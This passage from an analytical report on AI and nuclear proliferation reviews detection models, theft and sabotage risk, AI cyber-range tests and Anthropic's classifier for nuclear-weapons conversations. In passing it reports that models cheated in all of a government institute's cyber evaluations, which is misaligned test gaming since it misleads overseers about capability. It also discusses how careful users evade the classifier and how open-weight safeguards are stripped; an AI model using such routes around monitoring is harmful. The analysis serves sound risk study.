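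The calibration is a bigger problem. Allison and Herzog say they chose the steepness of the curve to match the IAEA's planning target of about 90% for detecting a significant diversion of material. But their formula gives a chance of detection above 99.99% at the starting gap of −30, and 90% only when the detectors' lead has shrunk to about 5 points. The target is also a poor guide to the chance of finding an undeclared plant, because the IAEA sets it for diversions of material.

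A gentler curve that did give 90% at the starting gap would hardly change the three fixed-rate results, but it would weaken the argument for the crash programme. In the Limited AI case, the expected number of undetected attempts would fall from about 0.18 to 0.05, a cut of roughly 70% rather than the paper's 98%. Better detection would still be worth having, but it would no longer come close to eliminating the risk.

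The near-zero result also depends on stopping the calculation after ten years. With the crash programme, P keeps growing towards 120 while D stays at 82, and P overtakes D after about 10.3 years, just outside the period the model counts. This contradicts the paper's statement in its worked example that the proliferator never catches up. In the Limited AI case, the programme delays the overtaking by roughly four years, and detectors would need further upgrades to stay ahead after that.

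Raising the detection floor from 10% to 15% would reduce the risk by less than 6% in every scenario, although the paper claims it would halve the risk in those with explosive AI growth. In Equation 5, the chance of escaping detection is proportional to one minus the floor, which falls only from 0.90 to 0.85. Halving the risk would require raising the floor to 55%. The paper's sensitivity test also contradicts the claim, because lowering the floor from 25% to 5% raises the risk by only about a quarter. The paper still ranks the floor as one of the two strongest policy levers, ahead of inputs that shift the result by about 40%.

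The version in which opportunity leads to more attempts has similar errors. According to the text, the attempt rate doubles when the proliferator is about 45 points ahead and approaches its maximum above 80. Under the stated formula, the rate doubles at a lead of about 33 points, and a lead of 80 is impossible because P cannot exceed 120 and D never falls below 50. Using the stated inputs in the equations gives about 0.42 for Disruptive AI and 1.34 for Transformative AI, compared with the published 0.36 and 1.44. These differences are too small to change the general finding that attempts prompted by opportunity could matter more than better hiding alone.

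### What an undetected attempt leaves out

The model covers the number of attempts and their detection, but Allison and Herzog at one point describe undetected attempts as successful ones. An undetected programme can still fail for technical reasons, and other governments may learn about a programme but be unable or unwilling to stop it. The model leaves out both possibilities, so its results are not estimates of how many states would get the bomb.

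The model also tests each attempt for detection only once, using the gap at the moment the attempt begins. Real programmes take years and could be discovered in any of them. If a programme lasted five years and the 10% floor applied separately to each year, the chance of detection over its life would be 41%, and the Transformative AI result would fall from 0.40 to about 0.26. Slow programmes would therefore benefit less from better hiding than the model implies. AI that shortened a programme would also lower its chance of detection, an effect the model leaves out.

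Treating attempts as independent probably causes an error in the opposite direction. One state's secret programme can frighten a rival into starting its own, so attempts may come in clusters. The authors acknowledge this and say their attempt rate leaves out alliances, regional rivalries and domestic politics.

The choice of states limits what the model can show about AI. The attempt rate is based on about ten states that already have complete knowledge of the nuclear fuel cycle. AI that replaces missing expertise would help them less than it would help a beginner, so for these states the argument depends on AI making a programme smaller, faster or easier to hide. Allison and Herzog also suggest that states once put off by the complexity of the work may come to see a bomb as feasible. That would add states with fewer resources to the pool, but the model does not represent them separately,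 and it leaves out non-state groups entirely.

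## The view that for non-state groups theft and sabotage matter more than bomb design

A non-state group would have to steal or buy its fissile material, so nuclear security specialists worry more about AI helping such a group get past the protection around the material than about AI helping it design a bomb.

The two main statements of this view come from a single project, in which the Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation brought AI developers together with nuclear security experts in the second half of 2025. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) describes two virtual meetings, in July and October, and consultations with experts from both fields. The Forum's own summary, published in January 2026, also mentions in-person workshops. Neither publication reports any tests of AI models, and the Forum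 calls its list of worrying capabilities preliminary. The Forum paid for the workshops and has an interest in the conclusions because its members develop AI models, although Case Lackner and Kara present their findings as independent.

### Theft and sabotage are different dangers

The experts named two outcomes as the most serious. One is the theft of nuclear material, mainly Category I material, in a form and quantity that someone might be able to use in a nuclear device. The other is sabotage of a nuclear facility that releases enough radiation to severely harm people and the environment.

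Of the two, only theft can lead to proliferation, because sabotage gives the attacker no weapon and no nuclear material, however much damage the radioactive release does. Sabotage can even slow proliferation. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It makes sense to consider theft and sabotage together mainly because the same guards, barriers and computer security protect against both. If AI weakened those protections, both risks could rise, but a greater risk of sabotage would not by itself make a new nuclear weapon more likely.

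Case Lackner and Kara think a group with stolen material probably could not build a modern nuclear weapon, but might be able to build a crude device using information that is already public. If they are right, AI advice on design would add less to the danger than AI help with getting the material.

### What AI might add to an attack

The Forum lists three ways an AI model could help an attacker. The model could infer a site's weaknesses from scattered public information, help develop and compare plans, or produce convincing false messages to deceive staff. All three capabilities depend on finding and combining information, and they would also be useful against other critical infrastructure.

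Regulators and operators publish a great deal about civilian nuclear sites so that the public can hold them to account. The volume and technical detail of these documents used to give some protection, because few people could read them all or see how they related to each other. People also often had to request them. Many are now online, and an AI model could do much of the reading.

Case Lackner and Kara divide an attack into choosing a target, planning and acquiring skills, and carrying it out. The experts generally expected AI to help most with choosing a target and planning. An attacker would probably still need to enter the most dangerous sites in person. Some participants pointed out that older software can already search large amounts of data, so it is uncertain how much the newest models add.

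For these reasons, the Forum calls AI a possible accelerant of existing threats. AI could add to the danger even without new methods of attack, because a group that would once have given up at the planning stage might now go ahead, leaving guards with an extra attacker to face. Case Lackner and Kara say that help with gathering and analysing information might significantly increase what even a less capable actor could do. This differs from Bajema and Zarka's finding that AI mainly helps stronger actors, but planning a theft depends much more on information than running an enrichment plant does.

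### Why layered protection limits the help

Nuclear sites rely on "defence in depth", which means surrounding a target with several independent physical and digital protections so that no single failure exposes it. These protections only have to reveal an attack and slow it down until armed responders arrive.

The effect of AI depends on how many of these layers it weakens. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a site has four independent layers and an attacker has a one-in-five chance of beating each. The chance of beating all four is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 1 in 625. If AI doubled the attacker's chance against one layer, the overall chance would double to about 1 in 310. If it doubled the chance against every layer, the overall chance would rise sixteenfold, to about 1 in 39.

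Defence in depth therefore protects well against narrow help but less well against help that applies everywhere. It is also weaker if the layers are not truly independent. Case Lackner and Kara warn that AI might find a weakness that several systems share, and recommend that operators analyse safety, security and day-to-day operations together.

The IAEA recommends a "graded approach", in which governments and operators give the strictest protection to the most dangerous material. AI would help attackers most at lightly guarded sites, which should hold little that a bomb-maker could use. But the IAEA's guidance is not binding, so some of these sites may hold more. If AI makes it easier to compare sites, the danger will depend more on the worst-protected store of weapons-usable material than on the average one.

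Some protections will also last better than others. A thick wall or an armed guard will be about as effective after a new AI model is released as before. Secrecy is more fragile, especially where it relied on nobody having the time to piece together public documents. Case Lackner and Kara therefore want operators to give more attention to data security, and they suggest that governments reconsider how much they publish about nuclear sites. Publishing less would, however, make it harder for outsiders to notice safety problems.

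The Forum suggests that testing and strengthening nuclear sites may be more useful than focusing on AI models, since few pieces of nuclear knowledge are harmful by themselves. The Forum's members have an interest in this conclusion, because they would otherwise have to do more of the work. But Case Lackner and Kara give a separate reason to expect most of the burden to fall on the nuclear sector: safeguards are easy to remove from open-weight models.

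### What the Nuclear Threat Initiative's interviews add

*Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a broader study, points to a different way of getting material. A team at the Nuclear Threat Initiative interviewed 32 senior experts on nuclear security and technology. The team includes the prevention of nuclear war in "nuclear security", and its six interview questions were mostly about whether someone might use existing weapons, with none directly about acquiring them. The study also sets aside the question of uplift for actors with little capability. It reports a range of opinions rather than a consensus, and does not give the number of interviewees who held each one.

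Several interviewees were seriously concerned that AI combined with advanced manufacturing could make secret uranium enrichment easier. One noted that a year's fuel for a large power reactor takes many times as much enrichment as a single nuclear explosive. A plant intended only for weapons could therefore be much smaller than a commercial one.

If enrichment became easy enough for a non-state group, the case for concentrating on theft would no longer hold. The study does not show that this is likely. Even a plant that is small by industrial standards would be a very large undertaking for such a group, and the interviewees also stressed how hard it is to create and maintain a nuclear weapons enterprise. Their concern about enrichment applies much more to a secret state programme, and in that respect it supports Allison and Herzog.

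Easier enrichment by states could still affect terrorism indirectly. Shaw and colleagues warn that it could make the material used in a nuclear explosion harder to trace to its source. A government that might otherwise give material to a terrorist group has reason to fear being identified as the source, and that fear would weaken if there were more possible sources.

The interviewees also worried that adversaries could use AI to deceive or pressure the people who look after nuclear weapons, sending each person messages based on the detailed information that phones, apps and data brokers collect about them. Nuclear organisations vet their staff for loyalty and judgement, but Shaw and colleagues argue that vetting was not designed for adversaries who can persistently target large numbers of employees at once. The study is about nuclear arsenals, but the same problem exists at civilian sites.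 Because staff already have permission to pass through some layers of physical defence, manipulating them is one of the few ways in which better AI could weaken such a defence without anyone touching it.

### Known thefts and seizures

The best public record is the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, to which 145 states report voluntarily. From 1993 to the end of 2025, they reported 4,626 incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside proper control, according to NEI Magazine. The IAEA classed 359, or about 8%, as connected or probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. It could not determine the intent in another 1,120, and considered the other 3,147 unlikely to involve either.

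The total includes 730 thefts and attempted thefts, but very few are related to nuclear weapons. According to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026), most of the stolen or missing items were radioactive sources from industry, medicine or materials testing. Thieves may take the devices for resale or scrap. Such sources could contaminate an area but cannot produce a nuclear explosion. Almost 55% of thefts happened during authorised transport, but for the same reason this figure is a poor guide to the security of fissile material, which should travel under much heavier protection.

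Cases involving weapons-usable material are rare. Among incidents related to trafficking or malicious use from 1993 to 2018, the IAEA (2019) listed 12 with highly enriched uranium and two with plutonium. Most involved grams, and a few involved kilograms. An earlier IAEA count gave 16 trafficking incidents with these materials for 1993 to 2005. The longer period has the smaller total, so the agency evidently reclassified some cases, and neither count is exact.

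NTI counts nearly 20 known cases involving a total of almost 20 kilograms of material, 98% of it highly enriched uranium, and says that no case involved enough for a bomb. Even combined, the uranium would fall short of the IAEA's significant quantity, which contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. In June 2003, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Trafficking Latest Statistics Released*, police arrested a person trying to take 170 grams of highly enriched uranium across a border, about one-thirtieth of the amount at which Category I protection starts.

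Incidents involving nuclear material have continued to decline. The IAEA describes confirmed trafficking as mostly opportunistic and motivated by money, although a small number of cases involved coordinated activity. Its database also covers scams in which the goods were never radioactive. A group hoping to buy enough material for a weapon would therefore have to find a seller in a market with few real goods and some fraud. AI could help the group look for a seller, but it could not increase the supply of material.

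The record omits thefts that nobody noticed or that governments chose not to report, and a small seizure may be a seller's sample from a larger stock. The record is also a poor guide to what AI would change, because the known traffickers were mostly opportunists with small amounts to sell, whereas the experts at the 2025 workshops were concerned about planned attacks on guarded stores. Such attacks are so rare that past cases cannot show how much their chances of success would improve with better planning.

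### AI and computer intrusion

Computer intrusion is the part of the problem where AI has been tested directly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. A newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10.

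The simulation is easier than a real attack on a well-run organisation. The network is small, nobody is defending it, and it lacks the defensive software that such organisations use. The test does not penalise the model for actions that would set off an alarm, and it starts after the attacker has gained access to the network. For these reasons AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. In July, AISI also reported finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason for caution about the success rates.

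*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a separate benchmark, similarly found that frontier systems could complete a substantial share of realistic attack tasks but were not yet reliable from start to finish. Both sets of results probably understate what AI can do now, because AISI expected the models it tested to do better with more computing power, and developers have since released stronger ones, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

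Unlike corporate networks, the most important control systems at a nuclear facility are often air-gapped, meaning isolated from outside networks. A test that gives the model access at the start leaves out this obstacle. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", is closer to such a facility in one respect, since Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the ordinary computing part, but the newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Unfamiliar industrial equipment is therefore unlikely to stop AI for long, but the result does not show that a model could reach an isolated system. Stuxnet did get into an isolated system, though the attackers apparently had the resources of a state.

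Intrusion is also more useful for sabotage or for gathering information than for theft itself. It might reveal details that help someone plan a theft, or interfere with a site's security during one, but people would still have to enter the site and carry the material away.

Non-state groups may not have to wait long for the abilities that AISI measured. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. An attempt at The Last Ones with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model tested, cost an estimated $46, although the model typically stalled after about 11 of the 32 steps. AISI warns that the gap may not stay this small, because open-weight models had yet to match the large improvements in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.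 Even so, operators of nuclear sites would be unwise to assume that only law-abiding customers will have such tools.

### Could states steal weapon designs?

States could also use AI to steal secrets, and they are better placed than terrorists to use those secrets. It is uncertain how much they could steal, because the published tests involve poorly defended networks, while governments keep weapon designs on some of their most closely protected systems.

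A latent state would probably gain the most from stolen design data, because it already has the industry to use it. It could also train a specialised AI model on what it stole, which would ease the data shortage that Bajema and Zarka's argument depends on. But stolen warhead designs would speed up only weaponisation, not the production of fissile material.

For a less-resourced state, commercial secrets about enrichment would be more valuable than warhead designs, because its main obstacle is producing fissile material. A.Q. Khan's theft of centrifuge plans from Urenco is the obvious precedent. But Pakistan was slow to turn those plans into working machines, by Montgomery's account, which is a reason not to expect too much from such thefts.

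Not every theft of nuclear secrets would spread nuclear weapons. One expert whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed said that China and Russia had shown they could create weaknesses in an adversary's networks as well as exploit existing ones. Both countries already have nuclear weapons, so any designs they stole would only improve their own arsenals unless they passed the designs on.

Bajema and Zarka warned that digitisation would give hackers more to steal. Another interviewee imagined a fully digitised American weapons complex, with detailed virtual copies of its equipment and processes that would help engineers improve them. Shaw and colleagues support the idea but warn that a virtual copy of the stockpile would be a target and would need the greatest possible protection. A theft of data might also be harder to discover than a theft of plutonium, because a thief who copies a file leaves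 the original in place.

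## Should AI developers test for and block nuclear misuse?

Governments use inspections, export controls and guards to make nuclear weapons hard to get. AI developers can add another barrier by testing whether their models would help with weapons work, and by refusing or reporting users who ask for that help. Supporters think this barrier is cheap enough to be worth having even if the danger is remote. Sceptics answer that today's models cannot reliably give such help, and that even with good advice, an actor would still need fissile material.

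### The case for a cheap barrier

The precautionary argument rests on the size of the possible harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a nuclear explosion in a city would cost $1 trillion, and that a safeguard on an AI model lowers the yearly chance of such an explosion by one in ten million. The safeguard is then worth up to $100,000 a year, or $1,000 a year if it lowers the chance by only one in a billion.

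The case for a safeguard depends on how much it reduces the risk. Even if the risk is frightening, a safeguard that doesn't reduce it isn't worth building, so the sceptics' point about material matters even to someone who accepts the precautionary argument. Besides costing the developer money, safeguards can make a model overcautious, so that it refuses to help nuclear engineering students and hospital physicists.

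Testing is justified separately from blocking, because a developer that never tests will not know when a new model has moved from repeating textbooks to solving problems that used to need a specialist. A company also cannot easily judge nuclear answers by itself, since its staff do not know which details are secret and could fail to recognise a dangerous answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said it sought help from the US government because nuclear weapons information is sensitive.

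### Anthropic's work with the US nuclear weapons agency

Anthropic's partner was the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. In April 2024 its specialists began "red-teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet, or trying to make it give dangerous answers. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

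After a year of this testing, the two organisations began building a tool to catch misuse. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company to use it. Anthropic then turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

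Checking the classifier was difficult because the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used examples from the NNSA to generate artificial prompts, some worrying and some harmless. An Anthropic spokesperson said there were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, the NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

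In the results that Anthropic published in August 2025, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Since its only errors were worrying prompts that it missed, these rates imply that about 73% of the prompts were worrying. If there were 300 prompts in total, about 220 were worrying, of which the classifier missed about 11, and about 80 were harmless.

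The "96% accuracy" reported in Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) depends on the mix of prompts. With equal numbers of worrying and harmless prompts, the same classifier would have scored 97.4%. If nearly all the prompts had been harmless, it would have scored close to 100% while still missing one worrying prompt in 19.

The absence of false alarms is also limited evidence, because a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 3.6% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of 80 harmless prompts. Even a much lower rate would cause trouble in real use, because genuine attempts at misuse are rare. If a million conversations touched on nuclear subjects and 100 of them were genuine attempts, the classifier would catch about 95 of those. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one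 in a hundred flagged conversations would be genuine attempts.

The classifier produced false alarms in live use. When events in the Middle East led more people to ask about nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic corrected these with a second tool that reviews several flagged conversations together. The company said the classifier still performed well overall, but gave no error rates for live use.

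Missed conversations are harder to measure, because nobody knows how many there are. Anthropic reported that its classifier once caught the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. But their prompts were deliberately alarming, whereas someone planning a weapon has good reason to sound like a student or an engineer.

The classifier also covered only part of Claude's traffic, and Anthropic called it experimental. If it monitored a tenth of all conversations, a single worrying one would have a 9.5% chance of being flagged. If each chance were independent, someone who held 30 such conversations would have a 95% chance of triggering at least one flag, but the classifier would probably keep missing wording it had missed once. The tool is therefore better suited to catching persistent and careless users than careful ones. Anthropic said it was meant to identify misuse, but did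 not say whether a flag also stops the model from answering.

### The case that the danger is overstated

Sceptics doubt that a model would help a weapon-builder much. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, calls generative AI a flawed technology that fabricates answers and is often right only about half the time. She was criticising the use of AI in military targeting, so her figure does not measure how models perform in nuclear science. Still, unreliable answers are a concern in any field where a small error can ruin the result.

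Errors matter more when a task has many steps. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time and nobody checks its work, it will get all 20 right in about 36% of attempts. An expert who caught and fixed nine in ten errors would raise that to about 90%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a model's unreliability hinders beginners more than a competent team.

The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. It also invented facts slightly more often than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall and better at mathematical and scientific reasoning. A sceptic can reasonably point to the unreliable answers, and a supporter of testing to the gains in accuracy and reasoning.

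The argument based on access to fissile material is likely to hold for longer. However good models become, blocking design advice may do very little to reduce the danger from a group that has no fissile material. In the calculation above, that would make the safeguard's value closer to $1,000 than to $100,000. The argument is much weaker for an actor that already has material, such as a government with a civilian stockpile or an insider at a nuclear site.

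Khlaaf also objects to AI companies' priorities. In comments quoted by the AI Now Institute, she says Anthropic's safety policy has from the beginning focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harms from current chatbots, such as ordinary errors. This objection is fair to raise about a company's whole safety budget. It has less force against one classifier that uses a government list and a few hundred test prompts, unless the publicity about nuclear weapons draws attention away from more common misuse.

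Publicity is a concern because a company that announces a barrier against nuclear misuse also implies that its product is powerful enough to need one. Khlaaf made a similar complaint when Anthropic withheld a model because of its ability to find security flaws. In remarks carried by the AI Now Institute, she said the decision served the company's "safety first" image while preventing outside experts from checking its claims. She also noted that Anthropic had given no false-alarm rates and no comparison with existing security tools. Anthropic did publish a false-alarm figure for its nuclear classifier, but no comparison of how much more a user could learn from Claude than from a library or a search engine, which is needed to measure uplift.

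### Nuclear risk in developers' rules

Nuclear weapons have become less prominent in Anthropic's safety rules. An older Anthropic plan for stricter protections, known as ASL-3, named the misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear technologies. In August 2025, the same month as the classifier announcement, the system card for Claude Opus 4.1 had a heading for all four kinds of weapon but listed only biological results under it. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 still grouped the four together.

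By May the grouping had changed, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 described tests for chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and models acting against their developers' intentions. The Opus 5 card's table of contents has no nuclear heading either. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5.

Anthropic now uses two weapons thresholds, both for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, such weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons of this kind. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company's protections include real-time classifiers, rewards for people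 who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model. It calls the remaining risk of catastrophe low but "not negligible".

One likely reason for treating nuclear weapons differently under the same thresholds is that a team that used AI in place of a leading weapons scientist would still have no fissile material. Crossing the biological CB-2 threshold would therefore bring a catastrophe closer than crossing a nuclear version would. This is a good reason to rank nuclear misuse lower, but not to stop testing for it altogether, because a latent state may have the material but lack the scientist.

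The lack of a nuclear threshold does not show that Anthropic has stopped looking for nuclear misuse, because its thresholds do not cover everything it does. Anthropic built the nuclear classifier as part of its general system for detecting misuse, and it has a separate compliance framework for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

Other developers acknowledge the danger from weapons of mass destruction in general. Case Lackner and Kara cite the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main safety policy, as an example. But they found that AI developers discuss nuclear weapons less than biological or chemical ones, and suggest that this may be because developers think they can do little without nuclear expertise and classified information. If so, the lack of attention partly reflects who is able to run the tests, and is not a reason to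 expect that the tests would find little risk.

Anthropic offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, but they can choose whether to use it. Companies can also weaken voluntary commitments. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, analyses the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy. It welcomes the new public risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself. It also worries that other companies will use the policy changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

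The US government has gone a little further. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary framework for federal agencies to examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). A month is short compared with the year the NNSA spent testing Claude before work on the classifier began, although later tests should go faster because the specialists already have their questions.

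### Results that outsiders cannot check

A realistic test of how much AI helps people build nuclear weapons needs specialists who know how the weapons are made, but the law forbids them to discuss most of what they know. Publishing the test questions could show a proliferator what to ask. Publishing the graded answers could be worse, because a specialist who marks an answer correct confirms secret information.

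Anthropic's account leaves out what the NNSA's red team found. The decision to build a classifier might mean that the testers saw something alarming, or equally that they saw little but wanted a barrier in place before models improved. Both explanations fit the published facts, so the classifier's existence is very weak evidence that Claude could help anyone build a bomb.

Outsiders can publish their tests, but the results are limited evidence of how much AI could help someone build a nuclear weapon. A historian or physicist can ask a public chatbot for help with a weapon and publish its mistakes, but the result applies to one model at one time, and refusals may hide some of the model's capabilities. A failed request for a complete design also reveals little about how much the model could help a trained engineer with smaller, more ordinary tasks. If the chatbot gets something right, an expert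 with a security clearance may not be free to say so.

Secrecy can distort even a simple finding, as an episode from cybersecurity shows. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that an AI tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, attributing the claim to the head of the National Security Agency. An unnamed official later told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The agency and Anthropic declined to comment. The two accounts have very different implications for the security of weapons laboratories and other places from which weapon designs could be stolen, and the public cannot tell which is closer to the truth.

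The NNSA is also not a fully independent tester. Its work with Anthropic included finding ways to use Claude safely in top secret settings, as Axios reported, so it was a possible customer as well. By February 2026 Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). This need not have biased the tests, and an agency that guards weapons secrets has strong reasons to look for leaks, but it is another reason to want a second assessment from someone else.

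Relying on a single government partner also exposes testing to unrelated disputes. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Department of Energy then began reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of the technology, according to an NNSA spokesperson cited in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026). The dispute over military policy could therefore have ended nuclear testing that neither side objected to. *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude*, by Poulson, reports that Anthropic regained its status as a federal contractor on 12 June but does not mention the nuclear tests.

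The NNSA could publish some facts without revealing anything about weapons, such as which models it tested, how long it spent, and whether its testers compared people using AI with people using only open literature. A second team with security clearances, perhaps from another government department, could confirm the overall conclusion. Case Lackner and Kara recommend regular private meetings at which developers and nuclear security specialists can share sensitive information without attribution. These would help the two professions understand each other, since few people are expert in both, but would not give the public a result it could check.

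### Whom a model safeguard can reach

A safeguard on a commercial model affects only the people who use that model. Nuclear-armed states and many latent states can build their own systems. A less-resourced state can download an open-weight model and remove its protections, or keep its secret work off monitored services. If open-weight models are as close behind the best closed ones in nuclear science as they were in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, blocking help on closed models would delay a determined state by less than a year.

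Restricting one company's model also does little if its competitors offer the same help. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its latest models, and the company disabled them for all customers to comply. According to the Associated Press, more than 100 cybersecurity specialists objected in a letter that Anthropic's Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order deprived defenders of a useful tool. The dispute was about hacking, but the first point applies equally to a nuclear classifier that only one developer uses. Case Lackner and Kara see a lasting risk that some developers may not include adequate protections, through haste, ignorance or malice.

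A classifier that looks for talk of weapons also cannot catch most general technical help. A weapons programme could use the general skills that concern Allison and Herzog, such as mathematics and coding, without mentioning a weapon. Blocking those skills would also block much of what ordinary customers pay for.

The nuclear classifier may also focus on the less urgent threat. Its indicators concern weapons development, while nuclear security specialists worry more about theft and sabotage. Case Lackner and Kara want developers to stop models from reconstructing secret details of nuclear sites from public documents, though they think blocking every route is unrealistic. Safeguards against hacking could also help protect nuclear sites, although they weren't designed for that purpose. Anthropic lets Opus 5 look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled software,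 where attackers are more likely to look.

A nuclear safeguard is most likely to affect individuals and small groups who use an ordinary chatbot and take few precautions. Nearly all of them would fail anyway because they have no nuclear material. The main exception is someone who has stolen material or works where it is kept, and Case Lackner and Kara think even that person might need only public information to build a crude device. Detecting these users may be more useful than refusing them, because a refusal sends them to another source, while a flagged conversation could give the authorities a reason to investigate before any material goes missing.

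## Is it knowledge or material that holds each actor back?

People who expect AI to have little effect on nuclear proliferation usually assume that the main obstacle is fissile material, not knowledge. If they are right, even excellent technical advice would help most actors very little. The two terrorist groups that tried hardest never got material for a bomb, which fits this assumption. State programmes fit it less well. Some governments had money, foreign equipment and many years, but still failed because they could not organise the work.

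### Designing a weapon from published sources

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, tested whether a country with limited resources could design a bomb without access to secrets. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after analysts' name for whichever state might be next to build one. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified US records, the laboratory gave the task to two physicists who had just finished their doctorates. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original pair left in 1966. They could use the laboratory's computers but could read only unclassified literature.

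The laboratory had planned for one year, but the work took three. The physicists worked part-time, so the total effort was about three person-years. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at Livermore, told them afterwards that their weapon would have exploded with a force of the same order as that of the Hiroshima bomb.

Producing the material would have been a far larger job than the design. The experiment's report estimated that the plants would cost $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, and would employ several hundred people. With 300 workers, one year of production would take a hundred times as much labour as the entire design.

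Perfect AI advice could therefore have saved this imaginary country at most about three person-years of design work. That saving would not have produced a bomb any sooner while the country was still building its plants.

The experiment is weaker evidence about actors who have no good physicists. Asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested they could not. These three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and Livermore had picked them for their ability to do independent research. A state with few such people would gain more from a capable AI adviser than the experimenters would have, and a terrorist group with none might gain more still.

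The laboratory also let the physicists communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because an expert's raised eyebrow could have told them that an idea was wrong. AI might one day give that kind of help, and a model that did so reliably would save its users many dead ends. But Frank's colleagues could check an idea against results from real weapons, which a model trained on published sources doesn't have.

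The experiment stopped at a design on paper. Nobody produced the material or made the parts, and the physicists relied on Livermore staff to tell them that their design would work. A real Nth country would have to trust its own calculations or carry out a test.

Livermore's early history shows the risk of relying on calculations. Michael Aaron Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013) that when the laboratory opened in 1952, its designers had all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, the older American weapons laboratory, but their first two tests failed. They were attempting new kinds of weapon, which is harder than repeating an old one, but they also had far more information than any newcomer would.

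### South Africa, Iraq and Libya

South Africa built nuclear weapons quickly and cheaply. Sources collected in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* disagree on whether the effort began in 1973 or 1974. Jacques Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) dates the launch to 1974 and says the programme succeeded in five years. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the programme could make only one or two weapons a year at its peak and cost a tiny fraction of the defence budget. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* records that South Africa had made six weapons by the time it halted the programme in 1989. It then dismantled them.

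It could do this because it already had much of what a programme needs. Other countries had helped its civilian nuclear programme extensively in the 1950s and 1960s, and its own technical ability made it less dependent on imports than Iraq or Pakistan. In present-day terms, it was closer to a latent state than to a less-resourced one.

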